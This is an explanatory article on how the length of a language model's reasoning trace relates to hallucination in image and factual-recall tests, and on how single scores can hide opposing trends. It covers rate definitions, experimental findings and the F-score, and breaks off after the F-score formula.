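# Measuring reasoning and hallucination across generation lengths: single scores, trade-off curves and the area under them

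## What are reasoning length and hallucination, and how is each measured?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large body of existing text. Since about 2024, developers have been building models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning length is the amount of text in these steps. A model hallucinates when it produces a statement that sounds right but is false, or describes something that isn't in a picture it was given. Researchers study reasoning length and hallucination together because longer reasoning helps with some tasks and may do harm in others, which makes it hard to sum up a model in one score.

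### Tokens, traces and test-time compute

A *token* is a piece of text that can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters per token, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. Two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the average number of characters per token varies by language, so 1,000 tokens from one model may not be the same amount of text as 1,000 from another.

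A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are its *reasoning trace* (many papers call it a chain of thought), and the number of tokens in the trace is the *reasoning length*, or T. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on advanced AI, gives an example adapted from real outputs. A riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without a reasoning trace answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model went through the clues, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

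Writing out its reasoning helps a model because each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. Later steps can use the results of earlier ones, so the model can solve a hard problem as a series of easier ones. The gains are largest in subjects such as mathematics, where each step can be checked. In 2025, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist.

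*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, as distinct from the computation used to train it. For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by making the training runs bigger. Letting a trained model work longer on each question also improves results, and it lets the user apply more computation to hard questions and less to easy ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using the extra computation. A model can produce many independent answers, which some rule then combines into one, or it can write a single longer trace. Writing a longer trace has become the dominant method, and it is the one that changes T.

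Developers let customers influence reasoning length through an *effort setting*. OpenAI's current documentation lists values from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts them all, and gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the setting on its Claude models, describes effort as "soft guidance". At the low setting, a model skips reasoning on simple requests; at the highest, it always reasons; in between, the amount depends on the question. Because the setting doesn't fix the length, T has to be measured by counting the tokens afterwards.

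### Two kinds of hallucination

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a reasoning model counting three people in a photograph of four. A hallucination of this kind describes something that is not in the supplied image, and anyone who looks at the image can catch it. It can happen when the model misreads a detail. In another case from the paper, the model's reasoning trace drifted towards what is usual in language and away from evidence plainly visible in the picture.

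The other kind of hallucination needs no image. The model states a false fact from memory, meaning whatever training has left in the model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes researchers there asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who is one of them. It gave three different titles, all wrong. A reader can't detect this kind of error from the question alone and has to look up the dissertation. OpenAI's explanation is that such facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from enough text, but no rule gives a person's dissertation title or birthday, so a model that has seldom seen the fact can only guess.

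Tests of perception and recall measure hallucination differently. A test of perception checks whether the answer agrees with the image, which provides the evidence. When a question tests recall of an obscure fact, the best response may well be not to answer.

### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a program can compare the model's choice with the correct one. Open answers need some judgement, since "four", "4 people" and "two couples" may all be correct, so researchers often have a second language model compare the answer with a reference answer. Liu and colleagues use both methods on their image questions. For open questions that need several steps of inference, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decides whether the response agrees with the correct answer. For open questions about what an image shows, GPT-4o scores the response from 0 to 6, and a score below 3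 counts as a hallucination. That cut-off is a choice, and a partly correct description can fall on either side of it.

The *reasoning score* is accuracy on problems that need several steps of inference. The *perception score* is accuracy on questions about what an image shows, so a higher score means less hallucination.

Tests of factual memory usually allow three outcomes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, and sorted responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, because any contradiction of the reference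 answer counts, even a hedged one. The "incorrect" grade is therefore a little wider than OpenAI's own definition of hallucination, which covers only false answers that a model gives confidently. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted, and such a response is called an *abstention*.

A language model seems to do this grading reliably for short factual answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two grades. Zhao and colleagues also found two disagreements when they compared 300 of their own graded responses with human judgements. The questions cause more error than the grader, since Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, mostly because the wording is ambiguous or reputable sources contradict each other. Neither check covers long answers or image descriptions, where there is more to dispute.

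Tests also define the grades differently. *Cortex* (2026) keeps the three grades but gives its grader a shorter instruction, under which an incomplete answer is "incorrect". Under the SimpleQA definitions, an incomplete answer is "not attempted" if it doesn't contradict the reference answer. A model that gives only the year when asked for the full date could therefore count as hallucinating in *Cortex* and as abstaining in SimpleQA.

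Suppose a model is given 100 questions and answers 40 correctly, answers 35 incorrectly and abstains on 25. Its accuracy is 40%. Its *hallucination rate*, the share of all questions it answers incorrectly, is 35%. But it attempted only 75 questions, so its error rate among attempted answers is 35 out of 75, or about 47%. This is the error rate for a user who relies on every answer the model gives.

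Zhao and colleagues divide by all questions, as the 35% does. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, use the words "hallucination rate" for something else. They divide the incorrect answers by all the questions that the model failed to get right, abstentions included. (They also have a fourth grade, "partially correct", for an answer like 25 where the reference is 24.8; the invented model has none of these.)

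| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Hallucination rate, as a share of all questions | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 35 / 75 | about 47% |
| "Hallucination rate" in Jackson and colleagues | 35 / 60 | about 58% |

The figure in the bottom row measures how often a model makes something up when it does not have the answer. This is useful to know, but the figure can be alarmingly high even for a very good model. A model that got 95 questions right, missed 5 and never abstained would have a hallucination rate of 5% as a share of all questions, but 100% by the formula of Jackson and colleagues. Unless otherwise stated, "hallucination rate" below means the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly.

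Models with similar accuracy can give wrong answers at very different rates. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, but o4-mini was wrong on 75% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%. Nearly all of this gap came from abstentions, because o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%.

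The best models of late 2026 do far better, but the most accurate model still doesn't have the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind AA-Omniscience, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on that test, at 79%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate by the firm's formula, at 4%. Each score applies to a model at a particular setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 appears in the accuracy ranking with 77%, 78% and 79% at its three highest effort settings.

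### Length as a stand-in for depth

People who ask how longer reasoning affects a model are usually interested in deeper reasoning, meaning more steps of inference that bear on the answer. Nobody has a direct measure of depth, so they use the token count T as a proxy, though a rather poor one. T is exact and easy to obtain, and for some commercial models it is nearly all the information outsiders get. OpenAI's interface, for example, reports the number of reasoning tokens but withholds their text.

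Repetition can raise the token count without advancing the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 6,023 responses for words such as "wait" and "but", which a model uses when it stops to reconsider. The average response had 106 of these words, and "wait" made up 37% of them. Some reconsidering is useful, but past a certain point a model can get stuck reopening the same question.

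In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 kinds of logic puzzle, split each reasoning trace into single claims, and graphed which claims depended on which. Two traces from one model could both solve the same puzzle, one through a focused series of deductions and the other through diffuse reasoning. Models used extra tokens mostly for verification. Length is also a poor guide when comparing models. Kimi K2 averaged about 36,000 tokens per puzzle and solved 44% of them, while GPT-5 averaged about 13,000 and solved 54%.

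A longer trace also doesn't reliably mean that the problem needed more work. In the maze experiments of *Performative Thinking?* (2025), trace length appeared to follow a maze's difficulty when the maze resembled those in the training data, but not when the type of maze was less familiar. The paper concludes that length reflects how far a problem is from the training examples more than how much computation it takes to solve.

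The broadest evidence comes from *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight model variants on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions. It sampled 25 responses to each question, sorted them into five groups by length, and correlated length with accuracy. The average correlation was −0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1, so longer responses were more often wrong. Only 3 of the 32 pairings of model and question set had a positive correlation, all from the same model at its low effort setting. This doesn't establish that length causes errors, because hard questions may produce both long responses and wrong answers. But it is evidence against treating a high token count as a sign of good reasoning.

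Reasoning depth can also be measured in ways other than counting tokens. A language model passes each token through a stack of processing layers, and Chen and colleagues count the share of tokens for which the prediction settles only in the last few layers. That share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, but computing it requires access to the model's internal states, which outsiders do not have for closed models. *PHRBENCH* (2026), a test of how models reason from false premises, reports output length alongside measures of uncertainty, how often the model's predictions shift between steps, and how often the text branches into alternatives. Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, who study hallucination at different lengths, both count tokens, so their findings apply to depth only to the extent that it is correlated with length.

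At each value of T, a model has a reasoning score and a perception score, which need not rise and fall together. An extra 300 tokens may help a model solve a geometry problem but make it miscount the people in a photograph. This makes it hard to choose a single number for reporting a model's performance or comparing it with another model's. For this purpose, Liu and colleagues proposed RH-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the two scores against each other.

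## Does longer reasoning cause more hallucination?

RH-AUC is worth computing only if reasoning and perception performance diverge as traces get longer. Studies using questions about images and studies using questions that a model has to answer from memory have both found cases where models hallucinate more with longer traces. But the same models often hallucinate less with a little reasoning than with none, so hallucination doesn't simply rise with reasoning length.

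Hard questions can produce both long reasoning traces and errors, so experiments are more informative when they keep the model and questions fixed and vary only how long the model reasons.

### Questions about images

Liu and colleagues first compared eight reasoning models with the model they were built from, Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that accepts images as well as text. Every reasoning model did worse than the original on five sets of perception questions, at both sizes tested. Scores fell less for models trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that reach the right answer, than for models first trained to imitate worked examples.

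This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the reasoning models were trained differently as well as writing more before they answer, and either difference could explain their lower scores. Liu and colleagues therefore also made individual models reason for shorter or longer on the same questions, for instance by adjusting their internal states. As the reasoning traces lengthened, scores on both kinds of question generally rose and then fell. Scores peaked at fairly long traces on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, but at short or moderate ones on a test of hallucination about images. Both scores dropped when the researchers left the trace empty. Too little reasoning, as well as too much, can therefore lead a model to misdescribe an image.

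Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, found the same pattern with a different method. They had three reasoning models write their traces, cut each trace at a comma, full stop or line break, and told the model to answer at once. Because the shortened trace is the beginning of the full one, this shows what the model would have answered at each point. Two of the tests, MathVerse and LogicVista, depend mostly on inference, while MMStar and HallusionBench depend more on reading the image carefully. Early reasoning helped substantially, but the gains later levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points from its peak, which nearly cancelled what reasoning had added.

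Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, by their main error. Perceptual errors, such as misreading a chart, made up 55.23%, logical errors 33.05%, and gaps in knowledge most of the rest. Human reviewers checked 500 failures and found more than one type of error in fewer than 20, so giving each wrong answer a single label seems fair.

The paper puts the share of errors that the model would have avoided by stopping sooner at 32.35%, but it is unclear whether this is a share of perceptual errors or of all errors. The main text gives it as a share of perceptual errors, which would make about a third of them recoverable. The introduction says that most perceptual errors are recoverable. That fits only if 32.35% is a share of all errors, because perceptual errors make up 55.23% of all errors, and 32.35 out of 55.23 is about 59%.

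On either reading, the figure is generous because it counts an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at *any* earlier cut, and a model that wavers between options will sometimes land on the right one by luck. A single cut at a fixed point in the trace recovered between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors. Stopping early also loses the questions that the model would have got right only later. This is how many errors can be "recoverable" even when the net decline is a couple of points.

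### Visual forgetting

Both groups think the decline happens because the model relies less and less on the image as it writes, which Tian and colleagues call *visual forgetting*. These models convert both images and text into tokens. When a model produces a new token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called *attention*, that affects how much that token contributes to the new one. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning model put less weight on the image than a model without reasoning training, and even less when they lengthened its trace. Tian and colleagues tracked one example token by token and found that the image's share of attention fell to almost nothing within about 250 tokens.

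These attention maps are suggestive, but part of the fall in attention to the image is arithmetic. The attention weights for each new token add up to one, so the image shares a fixed total with all the text written so far. As the text grows, the image's share will tend to shrink, even if the model has already extracted all the information it needs from the image.

A better test is to change the model's access to the image and see whether its answers change. Tian and colleagues did this by inserting the image again at four points in the reasoning trace. Accuracy rose by about 1.5 points, which suggests that fading attention to the image is more than a harmless side effect of writing more text. For one of the models, VLAA-Thinker, the average over ten tests rose from 51.7% to 53.2%. When they inserted only a sentence, such as "I have to look back", the average rose to 52.3%. So a reminder to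 check accounts for some of the gain, and the image itself plausibly accounts for the rest.

The experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the attention maps because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on the other, whereas the maps show only that the two happen together as the trace grows. It still leaves room for doubt, because inserting an image also interrupts the trace. Inserting a blank picture in the same places would show how much the interruption matters. The gain is also small compared with the number of perceptual errors, though the researchers inserted the image at a lower resolution, which may have limited the benefit. Visual forgetting looks like one of several sources of perceptual errors. Some of these errors are probably misreadings that would happen at any length.

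Tian and colleagues also measured perception partway through a trace. GPT-5, without seeing the question, wrote short statements about each picture, half of them true and half false. The researchers then interrupted Qwen2.5-VL at various points in its reasoning and asked it whether a statement was correct. Its accuracy fell as the trace went on, to near 50%, the level expected from guessing. This test measures perception more directly than attention does, since it checks whether the model can still report what is in the picture.

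Tian and colleagues then used the same statements to train a model with reinforcement learning. The model got extra reward for judging the statements correctly in the middle of its reasoning, with more weight on the later ones. Its accuracy on the statements stayed at around 90% throughout, which is unsurprising because it had practised on them. But its accuracy on ordinary test questions also kept rising with the length of the trace, while the comparison model's accuracy fell towards the end. Its traces were about as long as Vision-R1's, averaging 284 tokens against 291. Training can therefore remove the late decline, which means that writing more does not inevitably cause it.

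A model can apparently put more attention on an image without reading it any better. A variant of the experiment rewarded the model simply for putting more attention on the image. Its average score was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training and 56.0% with the reward for correct judgements.

All of this evidence comes from short traces. Vision-R1 averaged between 239 and 341 tokens depending on the test, whereas commercial models can now write tens of thousands. Most of the models also derive from Qwen2.5-VL, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study. Tian and colleagues tried their training method on a newer model, Qwen3-VL, where it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 3.9 points. This suggests that the newer model had a similar weakness, although they inferred it from the improvement and didn't measure the decline.

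*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models and examines their traces as well as their answers. It has 1,340 questions about images and videos, each with a checked list of the steps needed to answer it. A language model compares each trace with the list and marks hallucinations of knowledge, perception or reasoning. For five models whose traces can be inspected, Huang and colleagues correlated the hallucination rate with the length of the trace relative to that of the reference solution.

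The correlations were positive but tiny. For perception they ran from 0.05 to 0.12 and for reasoning from 0.05 to 0.23. Even the largest means that length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in hallucination. (The paper describes the perception correlations as generally non-significant, but its table marks four of the five as significant. With this many questions, a correlation can be statistically significant and still hardly matter.)

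For three of the five models, length was clearly more strongly linked to reasoning errors than to perceptual ones, which is not what we would expect from visual forgetting. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models overthink after they have finished reading the image. Their data can't really settle this, because each model ran only at its default setting and length varied only from question to question. Dividing by the length of the reference solution partly adjusts for difficulty, but a question with a short solution can still be hard.

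*MM-THEBench* also found that the final answer is often still right when the trace contains a perceptual hallucination. Perceptual hallucinations were the most common kind, but they were less strongly associated with wrong answers than reasoning hallucinations. A test that grades only the final answer will miss many of them, so a longer trace could contain more false statements about an image without changing the perception score.

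### Questions answered from memory

Longer reasoning affects hallucination differently when a model answers from memory and has no image to lose track of. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models at several reasoning lengths, without letting them look anything up. They used three sets of questions: SimpleQA; FACTS Parametric, which resembles search engine queries; and FRAMES, which requires facts that depend on one another, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

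Longer reasoning barely improved accuracy. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest and got about the same number of questions right. Hallucination rates mostly did not improve, and for several models they got much worse. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate rose by over 15 percentage points as its average trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

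Almost all of the increase in hallucination for gpt-oss-20b came from questions that it had declined to answer at low effort. Longer reasoning seldom turned right answers into wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues examined the questions on which the model hallucinated at high effort but not at low effort. At low effort, it had abstained on 95.0% of these questions in SimpleQA and on more than 85% in each of the other two sets.

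The hallucination rate is the product of two quantities:

hallucination rate = share of questions attempted × error rate among attempted answers

Suppose a model attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets a third of them wrong. Its hallucination rate, as a share of all 100 questions, is 20%. If it reasons for longer and attempts 90, still getting a third of them wrong, the rate rises to 30%. Its answers are as reliable as before, and it gets 20 more questions right. Whether the change is harmful depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

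In practice, the models' correct answers increased by far less than that. The models could not answer most of the extra questions they attempted, which is presumably why they had abstained before.

When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to answer only if sure, it declined over 80% of the questions, so they dropped that instruction for this model. Its 15-point rise is still valid as a comparison across its own effort settings, but its hallucination rates aren't comparable with those of models that did get the instruction. The wording of the instruction can easily affect hallucination more than the length of the trace does. Without any encouragement to abstain, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both hallucinated on more than 70% of SimpleQA questions, and the small open model Qwen3-8B on more than 90%.

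More reasoning may make a model more willing to answer because of *confirmation bias*, a tendency to collect support for an idea one already has. Zhao and colleagues found what looks like this bias in the traces of gpt-oss-20b. When asked about an award, the model first wrote that a researcher had received it "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned documents it could not consult, such as the researcher's CV, and soon wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. At low effort, the model went through a few possibilities for the same question and then abstained.

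One statistic offered in support is how early the model's final answer first appears in wrong SimpleQA responses. It appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer still appeared after more tokens at high effort than at low effort. Over four-fifths of the high-effort trace came after the wrong answer first appeared, and the model often spent it repeating that answer and adding invented details. This fits confirmation bias, but the model could also be trying to check its answer and failing because it has nothing to check it against.

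With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of room before it had finished reasoning, so it said it didn't know. With 512 tokens it could finish, and it sometimes gave a confident wrong answer. In these cases, the hallucination rate was low at short lengths because the model was cut off, not because it had better judged what it knew.

### The information limit

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more reasoning doesn't retrieve more facts. They consider an idealised question whose answer is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates, with no other fact that gives a hint. A stranger's birthday comes close. Anything the model knows about the answer must have come from its training. When it then reasons without outside sources, there is a chain of dependence:

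correct answer → trained model → trace → final answer

Information about the correct answer can get lost at any of these arrows. None can come in after the training, because from then on nothing in the chain has any contact with the fact itself. It follows that the final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the trained model did before it wrote a word, however long the trace. This is an application of a standard result called the *data-processing inequality*. If *I* stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, the theorem says:

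*I*(correct answer; final answer) ≤ *I*(correct answer; trace) ≤ *I*(correct answer; trained model)

Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this into a minimum failure rate. If *I* is now the information held by the trained model,

probability of failing to give the correct answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

A birthday has 366 possible values. If the model has learned nothing about a particular birthday, *I* is zero and the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88%. This bound is somewhat loose, since pure guessing would fail more than 99% of the time, but it applies equally to traces of 300 and 300,000 tokens.

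Abstentions count as failures in this formula, so the theorem limits accuracy but does not determine the hallucination rate. A model with no information about people's birthdays has a hallucination rate of zero if it always abstains and above 99% if it always guesses. The proof does not show that longer reasoning makes a model more likely to guess. Zhao and colleagues report this as an observation and leave its cause for later work.

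The theorem also doesn't determine how much reasoning a model needs to retrieve what it does know. Zhao and colleagues call a situation *compute-limited* when the information is there but hard to reach, so more computation can help. It is *information-limited* when the information is missing or very weak, so more computation is wasted. Most sets of questions will contain both kinds of situation.

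### Cases where more reasoning helps

The clearest compute-limited results come from switching reasoning on. Zhao and colleagues compared six models with reasoning off, or at a minimal setting, and with a modest amount of it. These are the SimpleQA results, each given as the figure without reasoning and then the figure with it:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
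| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% |

Four of the six models hallucinated less with reasoning on. GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers and twice as many right ones. The two Qwen models hallucinated less only because they abstained far more often, and they got no more questions right.

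GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate fell from about 82% with no reasoning to 41% with about 300 tokens of reasoning, then rose above 55% at 3,300 tokens. A researcher who compared only the first two settings would conclude that reasoning halves hallucination, while one who compared only the last two would conclude that it makes hallucination considerably worse.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even when its overall performance improves greatly. On FRAMES, GPT-5 hallucinated on 10.4% of questions without reasoning and on 15.4% with it. But without reasoning, it abstained on three-quarters of the questions. With reasoning, its accuracy across all questions rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, and its error rate on the questions it attempted fell from about 42% to about 19%.

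Some models also hallucinate less when they go from moderate to long reasoning. Grok-3 mini, a model from xAI, had lower hallucination rates at high effort than at low effort on all three sets of questions, by 4.4, 8.0 and 1.7 points. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model, fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA. The rates fell because the models abstained more often. In 93.1% of the cases where longer reasoning kept Grok-3 mini from hallucinating on SimpleQA, the model abstained. Longer reasoning therefore changes how often a model answers, and the direction of the change depends on the model.

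Using extra computation for repeated attempts had a more consistent effect than lengthening a single trace. Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. All five hallucinated less, again largely through abstention, and GPT-5 mini's rate fell by 8 points. A wrong guess may vary between attempts and so be outvoted, whereas in a single long trace it stays in the text and influences everything after it. Any harm therefore seems to come from continuing one line of thought, not from the extra computation itself.

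The information limit predicts that longer reasoning should work better if the model can bring in new evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination rate rose by over 10 points, even though it used nearly 20 times as many tokens. The comparison is unusually clean because the model and questions were the same in both conditions, but it covers only one model and 200 questions.

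### Newer models at different effort settings

The models in these experiments date mostly from 2025. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a range of effort settings. (This is a different group from the one that developed RH-AUC.) *HalluWorld* describes small simulated worlds in text, without images. A program tracks the true state of each world, so every answer can be graded automatically.

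One part of the test consists of maps with doors, keys, fires and floods. Its causal questions ask the model to predict what will happen, for example whether a route will still be passable after the water has risen for several steps. Another part gives the model a long record of commands and output from a computer terminal and asks what happened in it. Some of these terminal questions test whether the model recognises that the record doesn't contain the answer. The figures below are hallucination rates, with the terminal results converted from accuracy:

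| Model and effort | Maps, causal questions | Terminal, all questions | Terminal, questions testing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 19.7% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| low | 25.0% | 19.7% | 35.6% |
| medium | 24.0% | 17.8% | 36.5% |
| high | 25.9% | 16.1% | 38.5% |
| max | 27.1% | 13.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 24.5% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| low | 25.9% | 5.1% | 22.1% |
| medium | 25.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
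| high | 24.7% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| extra high | not reported | 4.7% | 21.4% |

More effort made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse at the causal questions and made no real difference to GPT-5.5. In the terminal records both models improved overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got better at every step, while GPT-5.5 made nearly all of its gain between no reasoning and low effort. (That first step may flatter reasoning a little, since *HalluWorld* generally allowed reasoning models 16,384 tokens of output and other models 256.)

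The questions that test uncertainty are the closest match here to Zhao and colleagues' abstentions. GPT-5.5 did worse on them at three of its four reasoning settings than with no reasoning, as one would expect if reasoning makes a model more willing to answer. But there are only a little over 100 such questions, and the gap between 19.2% and 23.1% is about four questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with reasoning, but neither result is strong evidence.

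*HalluWorld* suggests that extra reasoning hurts performance on causal questions because it gives the model more opportunities to make up plausible intermediate states. This explanation resembles the confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's traces, but it remains a hypothesis. *HalluWorld* counts any answer that is false in the simulated world as a hallucination, including a mistaken prediction about rising water, which would be an ordinary reasoning error almost anywhere else. The causal results may therefore have more to do with where reasoning fails than with a trade-off between reasoning and perception.

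On questions about what is directly visible in the map descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's hallucination rate fell from 2.8% with no reasoning to 1.0% at high effort, then rose to 2.5% at maximum effort. So there is little sign of a textual equivalent of visual forgetting, at least in descriptions of this length. Reasoning greatly reduced false answers in chess, where the rules and the position or list of moves settle every answer. GPT-5.5 answered 48.3% of questions falsely without reasoning and 0.3% with it.

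### When the trade-off appears

Longer reasoning tends to increase hallucination when the model keeps reasoning after it has used up the available evidence. If a question depends on a fact the model never learned, it reaches that point almost immediately. If the question is about a photograph, reasoning helps for the first few hundred tokens, but after that the model can lose track of evidence it had. If a search tool keeps supplying new evidence, or a chess position already contains everything needed for the answer, the model may not reach that point at any length researchers have tested.

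The size of the effect also depends on whether the model abstains at short lengths and on how it was trained. A model that already answers everything has few abstentions left to turn into errors. Training can make a model more cautious as its trace grows, as with Grok-3 mini, or keep its reading of an image steady to the end, as Tian and colleagues did. The evidence for images is weaker than the evidence for memory questions, because it comes mainly from small models with short traces and shows declines of only a few points, while declines on memory questions can exceed twenty.

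These results don't identify a single length at which the trade-off begins. GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA was lower with 300 reasoning tokens than with zero or 3,300, and other models and questions will have their lowest rates at other lengths. A result measured at one length can't show whether the model would have done better with more reasoning or less.

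## How can one score hide opposite trends?

A single score can mislead in two ways. It may be measured at only one reasoning length, or it may combine two abilities into one number, so that a gain in one cancels a loss in the other. People often confuse these problems, but fixing one does not fix the other.

Two invented models show the difference. Each pair gives the reasoning score and then the perception score, in percent:

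| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (40, 70) | (50, 60) | (60, 50) |
| Average of the pair | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Model 4 | (40, 50) | (50, 60) | (60, 70) |
| Average of the pair | 45 | 55 | 65 |

Between short and long reasoning, Model 1 gains 20 points in reasoning and loses 20 in perception, so its average stays at 55. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that length makes no difference to this model. Model 4 improves in both reasoning and perception, and its average rises by 20 points.

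At medium length, Model 1 and Model 4 have identical scores in both reasoning and perception, so reporting the two abilities separately doesn't distinguish the models. At short length, Model 1 is better because it matches Model 4 in reasoning and beats it by 20 points in perception. At long length, Model 4 is ahead by the same margin, so the ranking depends on the test length.

Reporting both scores solves the merging problem, but a tester who reports (50, 60) for each model still misses the opposite trends. Testing at several lengths doesn't help if the tester publishes only averages. A model that scored 55 on both kinds of question at every length would have the same three averages as Model 1, even though its scores never change. RH-AUC was meant to avoid both faults by using both scores at several lengths, though it gives Models 1 and 4 the same area, for reasons explained later.

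### Merging two abilities

Liu and colleagues also note that averaging the reasoning and hallucination scores can hide opposite trends. A short trace with few hallucinations but weak reasoning can have the same average as a long trace with strong reasoning but many hallucinations.

Weighting the abilities by importance can still hide opposite trends, because whatever the weights, some pair of opposite changes will cancel exactly. Whether Model 1 seems to get better or worse as its traces get longer also depends on the weights. Its combined score rises from 50 to about 57 if reasoning counts twice as much as perception, but falls from 60 to about 53 if perception counts twice as much.

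Another response is to replace the ordinary average with a harmonic mean, which is lower when the two numbers are far apart. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used one in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* to combine accuracy and token efficiency into a single score. They point out that a model with perfect accuracy and 10% efficiency would get 55% from an ordinary average. A harmonic mean gives it about 18%. This discourages lopsided models, but it treats the two abilities symmetrically, so (50, 60) and (60, 50) both come to about 54.5. Model 1's score would rise 3 to 4 points from short to medium length and then stay the same, although the trade is the same size at each step.

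Real models show this kind of cancellation too. Liu, Gangal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the text maps of *HalluWorld* with and without extended reasoning. Its overall hallucination rate barely changed, from 5.9% without reasoning to 6.4% with it. But the rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what was directly visible, and rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on causal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, and its overall rate also moved by only half a percentage point.

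The overall rate can also rank models misleadingly. Kimi K2.6 had a lower overall rate than GPT-4o (9.3% against 12.6%), but it got 47.4% of the causal questions wrong, compared with 29.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is therefore the better choice for someone who needs predictions about what will happen next. These figures are for types of question about a text description, but averaging reasoning and perception scores on images can hide differences in the same way.

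### The F-score

Tests of factual memory have their own merged number. It has a sensible purpose, because the simpler measures are easy to game. As *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes, plain accuracy rewards guessing, while accuracy on attempted questions alone rewards a model for avoiding anything difficult. Wei and colleagues therefore combined the two for SimpleQA. Their *F-score* is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number of abstentions, the two accuracies are *c*/(*c* + *i* + *n*) and *c*/(*c* + *i*), and their harmonic mean simplifies to

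F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

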